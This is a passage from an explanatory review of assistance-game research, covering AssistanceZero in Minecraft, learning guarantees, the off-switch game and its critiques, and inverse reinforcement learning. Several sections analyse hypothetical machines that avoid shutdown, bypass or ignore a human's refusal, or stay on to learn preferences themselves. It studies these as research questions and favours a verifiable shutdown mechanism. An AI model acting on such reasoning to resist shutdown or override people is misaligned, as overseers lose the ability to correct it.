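Here φ(τ) describes how much time the path spends near each point, so the first term is the reward the path earns. The second penalizes the path for differing from φ(θ), the pattern the robot would expect from someone with those preferences, and η sets how much weight teaching gets relative to earning reward. In the paper's example, this path visited both valuable areas, whereas the expert's visited only one.

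They compared the two demonstrators on 500 randomly chosen sets of preferences, with either 3 or 10 points to learn about. Teaching did better on all three measures: the reward the robot lost through not knowing θ, the error in its estimate of the rewards, and the difference between its expected behaviour and the correct behaviour. The differences were highly significant (F > 962, p < 0.0001). On the last two measures, the advantage was larger with 3 points, which are easier to teach. The robot learned best when it expected the human to be fairly competent but imperfect. It learned nothing if it expected random behaviour, and expecting perfection left it unable to distinguish between many different preferences that would lead to the same path. A program supplied every demonstration, so the experiment did not test whether people would teach in this way.

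Fisac and colleagues used a more realistic model of the human, drawn from cognitive science. The human in this model is noisily rational, meaning that she chooses better options more often than worse ones and is more likely to err when little is at stake. The probability of an action is proportional to exp(βQ), where Q is how well the team can expect to do after it and β measures how reliably she chooses. She is also pedagogic, because Q includes the effect of her action on the robot's belief. The robot is pragmatic, meaning that it interprets her action much as people interpret one another's remarks, as something she chose knowing that the robot would learn from it.

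In a simulated kitchen with four recipes and β = 5, this pair cooked the right meal 97% of the time, compared with 46% under ordinary IRL. When the human chose almost at random (β = 1), the rates fell to 29% and 24%, so a robot's skill at interpreting signals helps little if the signals are mostly noise.

Malik and colleagues then made such games much faster to solve. During planning, their algorithm has the robot's response to each of the human's actions. Because the human knows θ, the algorithm can use these responses to calculate what she would do for each θ, instead of trying every possible rule for her actions. This cuts the number of choices at each step from |Aᴴ|^|Θ| × |Aᴿ| to |Aᴿ|. In a game with two ingredients and three recipes, the standard exact method took 394.5 seconds and theirs took 0.11 seconds. With four or more recipes, the standard method ran out of memory, while theirs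 solved games with six recipes in under a third of a second. Their method also works when the human is noisily rational.

In the solution for soup and sandwiches, the robot starts with meat, which both meals need. A human who wants soup prepares tomatoes. One who wants a sandwich could usefully prepare bread, but she does nothing, because waiting is clearer evidence to the robot that she does not want soup. Waiting would waste time if she were cooking alone.

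How well the machine can help depends on the human's cooperation. In simulations by Malik and colleagues, a human and a robot made the right meal more than 90% of the time when the human took account of what the robot would learn, even if she made mistakes. When she ignored the robot, they succeeded about 70% of the time if she was otherwise rational and about 40% if she was not. A pilot study with real people gave some signs that they do teach the robot, but Malik and colleagues called the study "very preliminary".

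### Building houses in Minecraft

For years, researchers solved assistance games only with fewer than 20 possible goals. In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) used a game with about 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals. A human and an assistant build a house in a version of Minecraft, a video game in which players build things out of blocks, but only the human can see the plan. Both players earn 1 point for each block that either of them places or removes correctly, and both lose 1 for each mistake.

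The researchers first tried proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm that learns directly from rewards which actions to take. The assistant did nothing useful. Most of its early guesses were wrong and lost it points, so it learned to build almost nothing. Even after extensive tuning, it built only 7% of the house. The tuning included rewarding the assistant only for blocks it placed itself. The researchers warn that this could be dangerous because, unlike a shared reward, it might give the assistant a reason to stop the human from building so that it could place the blocks instead.

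Their own algorithm, AssistanceZero, separates working out what the human wants from deciding what to do. It extends AlphaZero, the program that mastered Go and chess by simulating possible moves and their consequences. AlphaZero needs to know the rules and the score, but an assistant doesn't know which blocks are correct or what the human will do next. AssistanceZero therefore trains a neural network to predict both, then searches ahead using the predictions. For each of the 1,100 positions in the grid, the network gives a probability to each of ten block types, including empty air, instead of listing 10⁴⁰⁰ possible houses.

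With a simulated human, this assistant built 27% of the house. The human needed 158 building actions, compared with 200 when working alone, and the pair completed 80% of the plan instead of 71%. When the researchers removed the network's memory of earlier moves, the assistant's contribution disappeared. One would expect this from the 2016 theorem, because an assistant without memory cannot carry a belief from one step to the next.

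To train the assistant, the researchers needed a realistic simulated human. They recorded 18 building sessions by five people, half of them alone and half with an experienced player helping, and compared eight models with the recordings. Models that only maximised reward were far too good. After ten minutes, real people had completed 80% of the house, while one of these models had completed 99%. The best model that copied the recorded actions predicted individual moves well, but its small errors accumulated and it completed only 41% in the same time. The researchers chose a model that completed 75% by planning ahead while staying close to the recorded behaviour. The assistants they trained with the reward-maximising models were the least helpful.

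They then compared AssistanceZero with two assistants trained more like existing AI products. The first had learned to predict the human's next action and acted when it was confident, much as a programming tool completes a line of code. The second had the same training and then learned to imitate the experienced player.

| Assistant | House completed | Human's building actions | Share built by assistant |
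|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.0% | 245 | – |
| Predicts the human | 89.8% | 240 | 2.3% |
| Also imitates an expert helper | 90.4% | 241 | 2.9% |
| AssistanceZero | 92.6% | 179 | 26.0% |

The imitator had few examples to learn from because the experienced player had helped in only nine sessions. Laidlaw and colleagues did not train an assistant on people's ratings, partly because it is hard to judge whether one step to the left is better than one step up.

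Sixteen people then tried the assistants, each building the same house five times. After a practice round, they built it alone, with the imitator, with AssistanceZero and with an expert human helper, in varying order and without knowing which helper was which. They rated AssistanceZero's helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for the imitator and 4.0 for the expert. They also needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than alone. Several were impressed by how it learned from corrections. If it built the walls too high and the person broke one of the extra blocks, it removed the others.

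This is the best evidence so far that an assistance game can produce a useful assistant for real people. But the task is less open than the enormous number of goals makes it sound. Every goal is a house, the human has a complete plan that never changes, and the computer can check each block against it. Someone who asks for help with a report or a holiday usually has no such plan.

### What can researchers guarantee?

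AssistanceZero comes with no proof that it will play well. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026), which Russell co-authored, gives the first efficient learning algorithms with such a proof, but for a simpler game. In each of the game's many rounds, the human sees her current preference and acts, then the assistant sees her action and responds. Her preference may change from round to round, but earlier rounds cannot influence it.

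The two players begin without a common language, so they have to learn what each action means while also using it to get things done. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues measure their success by "assistance regret":

(1 − 1/e) × (the most that any fixed pair of policies would have earned) − (what the players earned)

The number 1 − 1/e is about 0.63. Over T rounds, the regret grows no faster than roughly T^(3/4), so the regret per round shrinks towards zero. In a long enough game, the players therefore earn on average at least about 63% of what the best fixed pair would have earned. This guarantee covers the worst case, and they may do much better. The researchers also proved that no efficient algorithm can guarantee a higher percentage, unless a widely believed conjecture in complexity theory is false.

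The proof treats the assistant's policy as a list of responses, one for each action the human might take. For any preference, the human uses whichever entry serves her best. Each new entry therefore adds less when the list already has many, and good approximate methods exist for problems with such diminishing returns. The human works out what a planner controlling both players would have chosen based on past rounds, then plays her half of that plan. The assistant learns by trial and error which response to each of her actions earns the most reward. The method works because she changes her policy rarely and the assistant adapts quickly when she does.

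If the players agree beforehand on a code for describing whole phrase books, the regret grows only as about √T. Cutting the regret per round to a tenth takes about 100 times as many rounds with the code and 10,000 times as many without it.

These guarantees require the human to follow a prescribed algorithm, which is a demanding condition. They also assume that the assistant sees the reward after every round, which the 2016 game does not allow. The computing time grows with the number of possible preferences, which is acceptable for a list of a hundred but infeasible for 10⁴⁰⁰ houses. Each round is a single exchange, so the theory does not yet cover a long project with one lasting goal.

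### Understanding a signal in one step

The other theoretical advance of July 2026 concerns a game that may be long but in which the uncertainty can end immediately. In *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026) imagine a human and a robot building one of two shapes from four blocks, two of which they have already stacked. The wide shape needs both remaining blocks at the side, while the tall shape needs one at the side and one on top, in either order. The human places the third block and the robot places the fourth.

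Suppose the human wants the wide shape and places her block at the side. A robot using ordinary IRL reasons that someone who wanted the wide shape would certainly do this, and that someone who wanted the tall one would do it half the time. If b is the probability it gave to the wide shape beforehand, its new probability is

b / (b + ½(1 − b)) = 2b / (1 + b)

If b was 0.2, the result is only one third, so the robot puts the last block on top and completes the wrong shape. Placing her own block on top would not have helped, since that would have convinced the robot that she wanted the tall shape. Whenever b is below one third, nothing she can do will get her the wide shape. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac call such a robot incorrigible, by which they mean that the human cannot correct it.

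Their robot takes the reasoning two steps further by modeling a human who knows she is dealing with the IRL robot. If she wanted the tall shape, she would place her block on top, because that would remove all doubt. She placed it at the side, so the robot concludes that she wants the wide shape. The signal takes her no extra effort, because the block was needed there anyway.

The researchers proved that this reasoning gives the best possible result in every game where each goal has its own signal and no signal reduces the human's reward. They call these games action-separable. The paperclips game does not qualify, because making one of each slightly reduces her reward unless she is indifferent. Their algorithm checks whether a game is action-separable and, if so, finds the policies in time proportional to the number of goals multiplied by the number of actions for each player. This is about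 as fast as planning for a robot that already knows the goal.

The proof assumes a human who reliably picks the clearer signal, however slight its advantage. Someone who wanted the tall shape but thought only about the blocks would place her block at the side half the time, and the robot would then build the wide shape. If four people in five want the tall shape, this robot would satisfy 60% of such careless people, while the IRL robot, which always builds the tall shape, would satisfy 80%. If people signal as the theory expects, the first robot would satisfy everyone. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac argue that, even so, it is better to give people a way to control the outcome. The argument is good if people know that their choices are signals, but the researchers tested the method only by calculation, on two shapes.

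### Goals that people put into words

Most requests to an assistant come in ordinary language, and nobody can list in advance everything a person might ask for. In *Flexible Agent Alignment with Goal Inference from Open-Ended Dialog*, Ma, Qu and colleagues (2025) also drop the assumption that θ stays fixed. A shopper might begin by asking for cake ingredients, then decide on a vanilla cake for twelve, and mention only when asked that it must contain no dairy. In their version of the game, the human has a set of goals that can grow, shrink or change during the conversation, and the reward is the number of current goals the assistant satisfies.

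The assistant built by Ma and colleagues uses a large language model to suggest sets of goals that would fit the conversation, compare them in pairs and discard the unlikely ones. A person can read the resulting list more easily than the numbers inside a neural network. In simulated shopping, household and programming tasks, the assistant served the user better than assistants that kept no such list. Exact calculation is impossible when the goals can be any sentence, and Ma and colleagues make "no claims of optimality or convergence", so little can be inferred about this assistant's behavior from the theorems about what the best robot would do.

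Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026), in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, focus on when an assistant should ask a question. Their system, REVOIR, compares asking with acting immediately, as the robot with the box of old papers did with its table, but in conversation. To make this comparison, a language model generates several things the user might mean, gives each a weight and simulates the user's answer to a possible question.

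On a set of household tasks, REVOIR satisfied 56–59% of the user's preferences without special training. An assistant trained with other researchers' methods to ask questions satisfied 44% and asked about five times as many questions. REVOIR also did slightly better than an assistant that always asked. When users could easily correct an answer afterwards, REVOIR often answered first and waited for the correction. Ordinary reasoning models adapted poorly, and asked for less clarification the more they reasoned.

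These systems come closest to open-ended tasks, but their users were language models simulating people. REVOIR did not have an exact copy of its simulated user, which makes the test fairer. Still, that user always answered the question and had a definite intention from the start. REVOIR also looks only one question ahead, so it could miss a question that is useful only for the follow-up it makes possible.

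Another approach is to increase the user's empowerment, meaning their ability to bring about the changes they want, without guessing their goal. Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025) trained an assistant to do this in *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*. Such an assistant should do the routine work and leave important decisions to the user. It learns from existing text, without ratings from people. In an 18-person study, participants preferred it to a strong alternative 78% of the time. It made 38% fewer suggestions, and participants accepted them at a 31% higher rate.

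## Would an uncertain machine let people switch it off?

A machine with a fixed objective, such as fetching coffee, has a reason to stop people switching it off, because it cannot achieve the objective once it is off. Russell expects uncertainty about the objective to remove that reason. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) modelled this idea as a small assistance game in *The Off-Switch Game* and proved that it works under certain conditions. A robot that aims to benefit a person, but is unsure what would benefit her, does best to leave the switch alone and let her decide, as long as she decides well. Russell co-wrote the paper, and in *Human Compatible* he treats the result as an important step towards provably beneficial machines. Later researchers have changed the proof's assumptions one at a time and found several without which it fails.

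### One action, three choices

The robot is considering a single action. The action's value to the human is U, measured against switching the robot off, which counts as 0. The human knows U but cannot write it down for the robot, which has only a belief about it. The robot moves first, and it can do one of three things:

- Act at once, without consulting the human. This yields U.
- Switch itself off. This yields 0.
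- Propose the action and wait. The human then lets the robot go ahead, which yields U, or switches it off, which yields 0.

A rational human, in this game, lets the robot go ahead exactly when U is not negative. To see why waiting for such a person can never be a mistake, split the robot's expectations into two parts:

G = Pr(U > 0) × the average of U when it is positive

L = Pr(U < 0) × the average size of U when it is negative

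G is the benefit the robot expects from the action and L is the harm. Acting at once brings both, so it is worth G − L. Waiting is worth G, because the human allows the action when it is good and stops it when it is bad. Waiting therefore beats acting by L, and it beats switching off by G. Neither number can be negative. The incentive to wait, written Δ, is the gap between waiting and the better of the two alternatives:

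Δ = G − max(G − L, 0) = min(G, L)

The robot's incentive to let the human decide is above zero whenever the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad. The proof is closely related to the one about the value of information, because the robot learns from the human's decision whether U, the action's value to the human, is positive or negative.

Russell's example in *Human Compatible* is an assistant that considers booking its user an expensive hotel. It estimates that the booking is worth between −40 and +60 to her, with every value equally likely. On that estimate, there is a 60% chance that she would like the hotel, with an average value of +30, and a 40% chance that she would dislike it, with an average value of −20.

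| Robot's choice | If she would like it (60%) | If she would dislike it (40%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Book at once | +30 | −20 | 10 |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Propose and wait | +30 | 0 | 18 |

Waiting gains 8 points over booking at once, which is exactly the harm (40% of 20) that the user's refusal would prevent.

This works only if the robot treats the human's decision as evidence. If the switch went off at random half the time, waiting would be worth only 5, and the robot would do better to act. A person who stops the robot because the action is bad, by contrast, stops it only when stopping helps. In 2015 Nate Soares and colleagues tried to make a machine accept shutdown by adjusting a utility function it took as certain. At best they made it indifferent between disabling its switch and switching itself off, whereas uncertainty gives the robot a positive reason to keep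 the switch working.

### When the human makes mistakes

Suppose the user gives the wrong answer with probability e, however much is at stake. Waiting is then worth

18(1 − e) − 8e = 18 − 26e

and this falls below the 10 points for booking at once when e exceeds 8/26, or about 31%. The robot in this example will put up with a fairly unreliable human.

A second robot believes the booking is worth between +5 and +15. Booking at once is again worth 10 on average, and so is waiting for a rational user, because she would never refuse. If she might refuse by mistake, booking at once is better. The two robots expect the same average benefit, but only the one that believes it could do harm has a reason to wait.

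Hadfield-Menell and colleagues studied a noisily rational human instead, like the one in the simulated kitchen with four recipes. She lets the robot go ahead with probability

π(U) = 1 / (1 + exp(−U/β))

In this formula, unlike the kitchen formula, a larger β means a less reliable person. At β = 0 she never errs, and as β grows her decisions get closer to a coin toss. With β = 10, she would wrongly stop an action worth 40 points about 2% of the time, but an action worth 1 point nearly half the time. Across the range from −40 to +60 she errs about 14% of the time, yet waiting is still worth 16.5 points. If she erred at that same rate whatever the stakes, waiting would be worth 14.4 points.

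For a belief shaped like a bell curve, with mean μ and standard deviation σ, they proved that

Δ = σ² E[π′(U)] − |μ| Pr(C)

Here π′(U) is how steeply her willingness to allow the action rises with its value, and C is the event that she overrules what the robot would have done by itself. The first term is what the robot gains because her decisions depend on the action's value. The second is what it would lose if she overruled it at random, like the lightning. If her decisions did not depend on the action's value, the first term would be zero and the robot would have no reason to wait.

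Sometimes a machine should decide alone. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues imagine a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. The car has little doubt about what to do, and the toddler is a poor judge of its driving, so it would be irresponsible to give the child an off-switch. The example is persuasive, but the car reaches its conclusion by comparing its own certainty with the passenger's competence. A machine that underestimated adults' competence would reach the same conclusion about them. In other work from the same group, recounted in *The Veto Variable* (2026), Milli and colleagues found that when a person is not perfectly rational, a robot with a good model of her preferences can serve her better by acting on them than by following her orders to the letter.

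An overconfident robot is hard to correct, but a designer can also make a robot too uncertain. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested the effect of uncertainty on a robot that serves customers it does not know and receives a noisy signal of what each one wants. The robot was most useful when its uncertainty matched the evidence. Extra uncertainty made it more likely to wait but less useful, and the loss was greater when it had more actions to choose from.

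The bell curve and the particular pattern of errors made the mathematics convenient. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game* (Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues, 2017) allowed the robot any belief. It modelled a fallible human as a rational player who sometimes has the opposite goal, which works because with only two options every mistake means picking the worse one. In this analysis the robot needs five numbers: the chance that the action is good, its average benefit if good, its average harm if bad, and how often the human judges correctly in each case. These are enough only if, among good actions and among bad ones, the chance of a mistake does not depend on the stakes. For the noisily rational user with β = 10, whose mistakes do depend on the stakes, using them would give a value of waiting of 14.6, nearly 2 points too low.

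A simpler test holds for any pattern of errors. Waiting beats acting when

harm that her refusals prevent > benefit that her refusals throw away

where the robot averages both sides over its belief. In the hotel example, the left side is 8 times the share of bad bookings she stops, and the right side is 18 times the share of good bookings she stops. A user who never refuses a good hotel is worth consulting even if she catches only one bad one in ten. A user who catches every bad hotel but also refuses half the good ones is not, because she prevents 8 points of harm and throws away 9 points of benefit. People who oversee machines might expect to lose authority by missing dangers, but in this model they lose it faster by crying wolf.

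### When the machine can learn without deferring

Yudkowsky's objection to Russell's approach, the problem of fully updated deference, is more fundamental than the problem of human error. The off-switch game lasts one round, and the human's decision is the robot's only source of information. Yudkowsky asks what happens when the machine can stay in control, learn what people want by some other means, and then act.

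Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022), a blog post that quotes an exchange between the two men, explains the objection with a machine that has three equally likely theories of what people want: blue paperclips, red paperclips or yellow staples. When it starts making blue paperclips, its programmer lunges for the off-switch, so blue is evidently wrong. If the machine now guesses between the other two theories, or makes half of each product, it can expect only half of the best possible result. If it lets people switch it off, they will pursue what they want themselves, and shutdown is the best choice as long as they do more than half as well as a machine that knew what they wanted. If a million theories remained instead of two, people would need to achieve only a tiny fraction of that machine's result.

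Yudkowsky adds a further option, in which the machine stays on, finds out which theory is right and then carries it out. A machine that can do this expects nearly the best possible result, which is better than people would manage without it. If it can foresee that it will learn enough later, it already has a reason to avoid shutdown.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had noticed part of this difficulty, and wrote that a robot with other sources of information might prefer to learn from them before letting anyone stop it. In the hotel example, waiting is worth 15.4 points if the user errs one time in ten. If the robot had a perfectly reliable second source, deciding for itself would be worth 18, so it would give up as much as 2.6 points for the chance to do so. *The Veto Variable* concludes that deference depends on where the machine can get its information as well as on whether its confidence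 is justified.

Russell replied that the machine would still allow shutdown, for the reasons in the original paper, because its beliefs start out weak and converge only gradually. He also rejected the charge that a rule for learning preferences just moves the difficulty elsewhere. He argued that writing a correct program for square roots is progress compared with trying to guess the square root of a trillion-digit number. Yudkowsky agreed that a correct learning rule would probably be much simpler than a full description of human preferences, but said that if the rule is wrong, the machine "just goes and does the meta-learned thing you don't want".

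The answer again depends on whether the machine's theories include the true one. If they do, a machine that stays on because it judges that it can serve people better that way is right, and it should already have taken into account how much people mind losing control. But people most need an off-switch when they suspect that the true theory is missing, and in that case the machine's uncertainty does the least to keep the switch working.

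### When the machine's assumptions are wrong

*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) describes a robot with an error it does not account for. The robot chooses between a safe action worth 1 point and a risky one worth 2 − 52θ, where θ is equally likely to be 0 or 1 and only the human knows which. The risky action is therefore worth 2 or −50. But in one case out of ten, a programmer has typed a plus sign instead of the minus, so the robot calculates that the risky action is worth 2 or 54. It prefers that action either way, so nothing the human reveals about θ can change its choice.

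In half of the faulty cases θ is 1, and the robot then does 50 points of damage. This happens 5% of the time, for an average loss of 2.5 points. Because no outcome is worth more than 2 points, the human expects a net loss however well she gives instructions.

An off-switch does not help the human if the robot decides whether to obey it. The faulty robot treats a shutdown command only as more information about θ, and θ does not affect what it prefers. Carey then considered a robot with a fixed rule to obey the command. The human gets 1 point if this robot works, which has a probability of 0.9, and 0 points if it does not, so her expected score is 0.9 points.

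A fixed rule does not change what the robot is trying to achieve, though, so a faulty robot would still gain if the shutdown command never reached it. Carey examined whether designers could cancel that incentive by rewarding the robot for shutting down. A large reward made even a sound robot shut itself off, which left it useless. When the reward equaled what the robot expected from continuing, a slight disadvantage to avoiding shutdown was enough to make it accept, and a slight advantage was enough to make it refuse.

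The original theorem does not cover these cases because it assumes that the robot's beliefs are correct, given its evidence. Russell's advice never to rule out any possibility would help here. Suppose the faulty robot assigned a 10% probability to a sign error in its formula, and the human almost never erred. If the formula were right, she would hardly ever recommend the safe action. If she did recommend it, the robot's probability of a sign error would therefore rise from 10% to more than 90%, and the robot would choose the safe action. But this works only if somebody has included that error among the possibilities. Carey argues that no machine can reason about every possible world and every possible set of values, so real designs will rely on approximations that leave something out.

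A machine could also check its own model. Milli and colleagues proposed that a robot follow instructions for a trial period, test how well its model predicts them, and remain obedient if the model does badly. Carey replied with the example of a robot that cannot tell two of its actions apart, one good and one bad. The robot watches the human repeatedly choose the good action, counts every prediction as a success, and then performs the bad action.

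Carey preferred a small shutdown mechanism that engineers can verify separately and that works even when the rest of the program contains large errors. The learning system would need no incentive to remove the mechanism, and ideally a slight incentive to keep it. He thought researchers could probably design such a system within the framework of assistance games. His examples still leave uncertainty useful in ordinary operation, when the machine's assumptions are roughly right. In an emergency, people may be trying to switch the machine off because those assumptions are wrong, in which case the theorem's guarantee no longer holds.

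### When the robot knows something the human does not

In the original game, the human knows everything relevant to her decision. Garber, Subramani and colleagues, including Russell, gave each player some private information in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024). They found that even a robot serving a perfectly rational human sometimes does best by not waiting for her decision.

In one of their examples, a user wants to delete some files. Her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and only she knows which. Her assistant has code for one of the two versions, and only the assistant knows which. All four combinations are equally likely. Each number is what running the code is worth to her, and not running it is worth 0.

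| Her system | Old-style code | New-style code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks first, a user with version 1.0 will refuse, because the average for her row is −1, and a user with version 2.0 will agree, because hers is +2. The average across both versions is then 1 point. It rises to 1.75 if the assistant runs old-style code without asking and asks only about new-style code. The user then knows that any code it asks about is new-style, so she refuses it on version 1.0 and accepts it on version 2.0. The assistant risks one harmless failure to gain 3 points that a user with version 1.0 would otherwise have refused.

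If the assistant could tell her which code it had, she would approve the two good combinations and reject the others. The average would be 2 points, and the assistant would always wait. Garber and colleagues proved more generally that an assistant that can pass on everything it has observed never needs to bypass the human. Partial improvements in communication are less dependable. The researchers constructed games in which adding one possible message turns an assistant that always waits into one that almost never does.

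Giving the human more information can also make the assistant wait for her less often. In a variation with three versions of the operating system, the assistant always waits if the user sees only the first digit of her version number. If she sees the full number, the best arrangement has the assistant run one kind of code without asking, and the average score rises from 1 point to 4/3. The extra digit lets the pair avoid the worst combination, but only if being asked tells her which kind of code she is judging. Garber and colleagues found similar reversals even when the human infers nothing from being asked.

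In all these games the assistant bypasses the human because that is best for her by the measure both players share. Garber and colleagues argue that this may still be bad for her, because a payoff function may not capture everything a person cares about. They leave open whether situations like these games are common in practice, but they do show that uncertainty about preferences is only one kind of uncertainty that matters. An assistant that knows everything its user knows never needs to wait for her, and one that knows less than she does can always wait. A powerful machine may not know what its user wants but know far more than she does about the world, and the original theorem gives no general answer for that case.

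*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) takes a different approach to the same game. It specifies a small set of utilities for the machine and proves that they make it corrigible, meaning open to correction and shutdown, in an adapted version of Garber's one-round model. It defines an off-switch as functional if the machine always ends up off after it waits and the human answers "off". Such a design is less elegant than Russell's first principle, under which satisfying human preferences is the machine's only objective, but the machine's willingness to stop no longer depends entirely on its beliefs about those preferences.

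### When the machine has no use for information

Neth (2025), a philosopher of decision-making, examines the theorem in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*. The statistician I. J. Good's 1967 proof that free information has value assumes that the decision-maker maximises expected utility, is certain to revise its beliefs by Bayes' rule, and can learn without changing its options or goals. Neth doubts that real machines will meet these conditions.

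Some theories of rational choice give extra weight to the worst outcome. An agent that follows such a theory may turn down free information, because the information could mislead it and make the worst outcome more likely. Neth thinks designers might want such agents, since many people are cautious in this way and may want their machines to be too. Computation causes a further problem, because applying Bayes' rule exactly is generally so demanding that large systems can at best approximate it. Neth also argues that a machine that assigns any probability to revising its beliefs wrongly will face some situation in which its best choice is to refuse free information.

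"Some situation" is a weak conclusion, and it leaves open how often a machine would face one. Neth's point about misleading answers matters more in practice. Suppose the assistant believes that the hotel is worth between −10 and +90 to its user, so it is 90% sure that she would like it. Booking at once is worth 40, and waiting for a perfectly reliable answer is worth 40.5. Because the gain from waiting is only 0.5, the assistant does better to book without asking if it misreads her, or she misreports her wishes, more than about 1.2% of the time.

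At an error rate of 2%, waiting is worth slightly less than 40. Even after hearing her refuse, the assistant would expect the booking to be worth nearly 3 points to her, because it would judge that the chance of a misleading answer outweighs the small harm of a hotel she disliked. It would therefore be willing to hear her answer but would book the hotel even if she refused. Neth concludes that learning from a person differs from deferring to her, because an agent that defers gives up the option of acting after she refuses. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had drawn a close comparison between the two, but it is exact only when the human's answer is perfectly reliable.

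Neth accepts that if the assistant's initial beliefs were reasonable, it could be right to ignore an answer that is probably a mistake. But the off-switch game was attractive because it seemed to spare designers from specifying an objective correctly, and they now have to specify the initial beliefs correctly instead.

Neth then takes a higher-stakes example from *Human Compatible*, a plan to stop climate change that would permanently turn the sky orange. A machine that was confident enough might go ahead without asking, but this also depends on the size of the possible harm. Suppose the machine gives a 90% chance to a gain of 50 and a 10% chance to a loss of 400. Acting has an expected value of 45 − 40 = 5, while waiting for people who always decide correctly is worth 45. The machine would keep waiting for people until they erred about 47% of the time. So an uncertain machine is most willing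 to defer when it recognises that it could do something terrible. Neth's worry remains for a machine that does not recognise this, perhaps because nobody taught it that people care about the colour of the sky.

Asking can also take time and attention. Garber and colleagues credit Freedman and Gleave with showing in 2022 that the main results of the off-switch game hold only if there is no penalty for getting feedback. In the first hotel example, the assistant would accept a penalty of up to 8 points for an answer, but with the belief from −10 to +90 it would accept no more than half a point.

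### When people cannot rank the options

A rational human in the off-switch game can always tell whether an action is better than doing nothing. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, drop that assumption and show how the robot might acquire its beliefs in practice. In their version, the human first sends the robot a set of comparisons, such as which of two risotto recipes she prefers. The robot uses them to estimate her utility for every recipe, then decides whether to replace her usual recipe with a new one, keep the usual one, or leave the choice to her.

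They argue that the 2016 paper did not fully develop the game theory, and that Wängberg and colleagues left out the robot's learning and implausibly treated a fallible person as someone who tries to get the worst result. Their own results still agree with the 2016 paper in the main cases. If the human is rational, leaving the choice to her is never a worse option for the robot. If she sometimes errs at random and the robot is certain what she wants, leaving it to her is never the best option. If she errs and the robot is uncertain, the best option depends on the numbers, so uncertainty is necessary for deference to a fallible person but does not guarantee it.

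Benavoli and colleagues ran 1,000 simulations in which the robot learned the human's tastes from 30 noisy comparisons. A robot that kept only its best estimate of those tastes never deferred. Three robots that also tracked how wrong that estimate might be sometimes deferred, and they differed little even though two used fairly rough approximations. This is encouraging for designers who find exact calculations impractical. The simulation illustrates the theorem but does not test it independently, because both rest on the same model of the human. The researchers also count any failure to defer as disabling the off-switch, although a robot that changes a recipe without asking has not necessarily made itself impossible to stop.

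People cannot always rank two options. The difference may be too small to notice, as with two risottos that contain almost the same amount of butter, or a person may have more than one standard and find one risotto tastier and the other healthier. If the robot leaves such a choice to her, she may say she would accept either. The value of asking is then a pair of numbers, and the robot needs a rule for comparing that pair with what it could get by acting alone.

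Benavoli and colleagues consider two rules for differences too small to notice. A cautious robot defers only if the lower number in the pair is at least as good as its best alternative, while a permissive one defers if the higher number is. A robot with the same beliefs about the same person may therefore defer under one rule and act under the other. With several standards and a fallible human, they could prove only that the answer depends on the case. They expect a robot to defer more often when it has several utilities to estimate, because it would be less certain of them. That seems plausible, but they have not proved it.

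They also found that when each message lowers the payoff, a robot that is certain of the human's utility never defers to her, even if she is rational. People who want to keep a working off-switch should therefore avoid penalising a machine for the time it spends consulting them. A company that trained its assistants to interrupt users as little as possible would be imposing that penalty.

### What deference depends on

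An uncertain machine leaves the decision to people if it expects their refusals to prevent more harm than benefit, after allowing for the drawbacks of asking. It must believe that its action could do real harm and that people will usually notice when it would. People must have the relevant facts, or the machine must be able to explain them. The machine must also have no better way to learn what people want without giving up control, and it must act on such calculations.

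Designers can influence several of these conditions. They can build systems that track their uncertainty, make consultation easy, and require a machine to explain its proposals before anyone approves them. But the calculation always uses the machine's own estimates of the harm and of its user's competence and knowledge. If those estimates are badly wrong, the machine may refuse to defer just when a person sees a danger that the machine has missed. This is a strong reason to accept Carey's advice and build a shutdown mechanism that does not rely on the machine's beliefs about human preferences. Uncertainty is still useful alongside such a mechanism because it gives the machine less reason to work against it.

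## Can a machine learn what people want from what they do?

In the off-switch game, the robot observes a single decision and is given the person's reliability in advance. Outside such games, a machine would have to infer people's preferences and reliability together from their everyday behavior. Russell's third principle is that human behavior is the ultimate source of information about human preferences. The usual method for interpreting that behavior is inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), which runs into difficulty even when people never make mistakes.

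### One behaviour, many rewards

IRL starts with a policy and looks for a reward function that would make it the best. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, worked out exactly which reward functions qualify when the number of states is finite. Call whatever the person does in each state a₁. Her policy is optimal if, for every alternative action a,

(P₁ − Pₐ)(I − γP₁)⁻¹R ≥ 0

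R lists the reward for each state, P₁ and Pₐ give the probabilities of moving from one state to another under the two actions, and I is the identity matrix. The expression (I − γP₁)⁻¹R equals R + γP₁R + γ²P₁²R + …, which is the total discounted reward she can expect from each state if she keeps acting as she does. The condition holds when no other action would lead her to a better future, whichever state she is in.

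If R is zero everywhere, the left side is also zero, so the condition holds for any behaviour. This reward is therefore always a possible answer, as The Gradient's *Learning from humans* (2018) points out. Someone who cares about nothing has no reason to change what she does. Doubling every reward, or adding the same amount to each, also leaves the best policy unchanged.

Some of this ambiguity is harmless. Doubling every reward, for example, does not change anybody's ranking of outcomes. But suppose a man walks to a café every morning instead of the park. He may like the coffee, or he may be afraid of the dogs in the park. Either reward predicts his walk, and the difference appears only when the café closes. A machine that has inferred he likes coffee should look for another café, while one that has inferred he fears the dogs should suggest anywhere without them.

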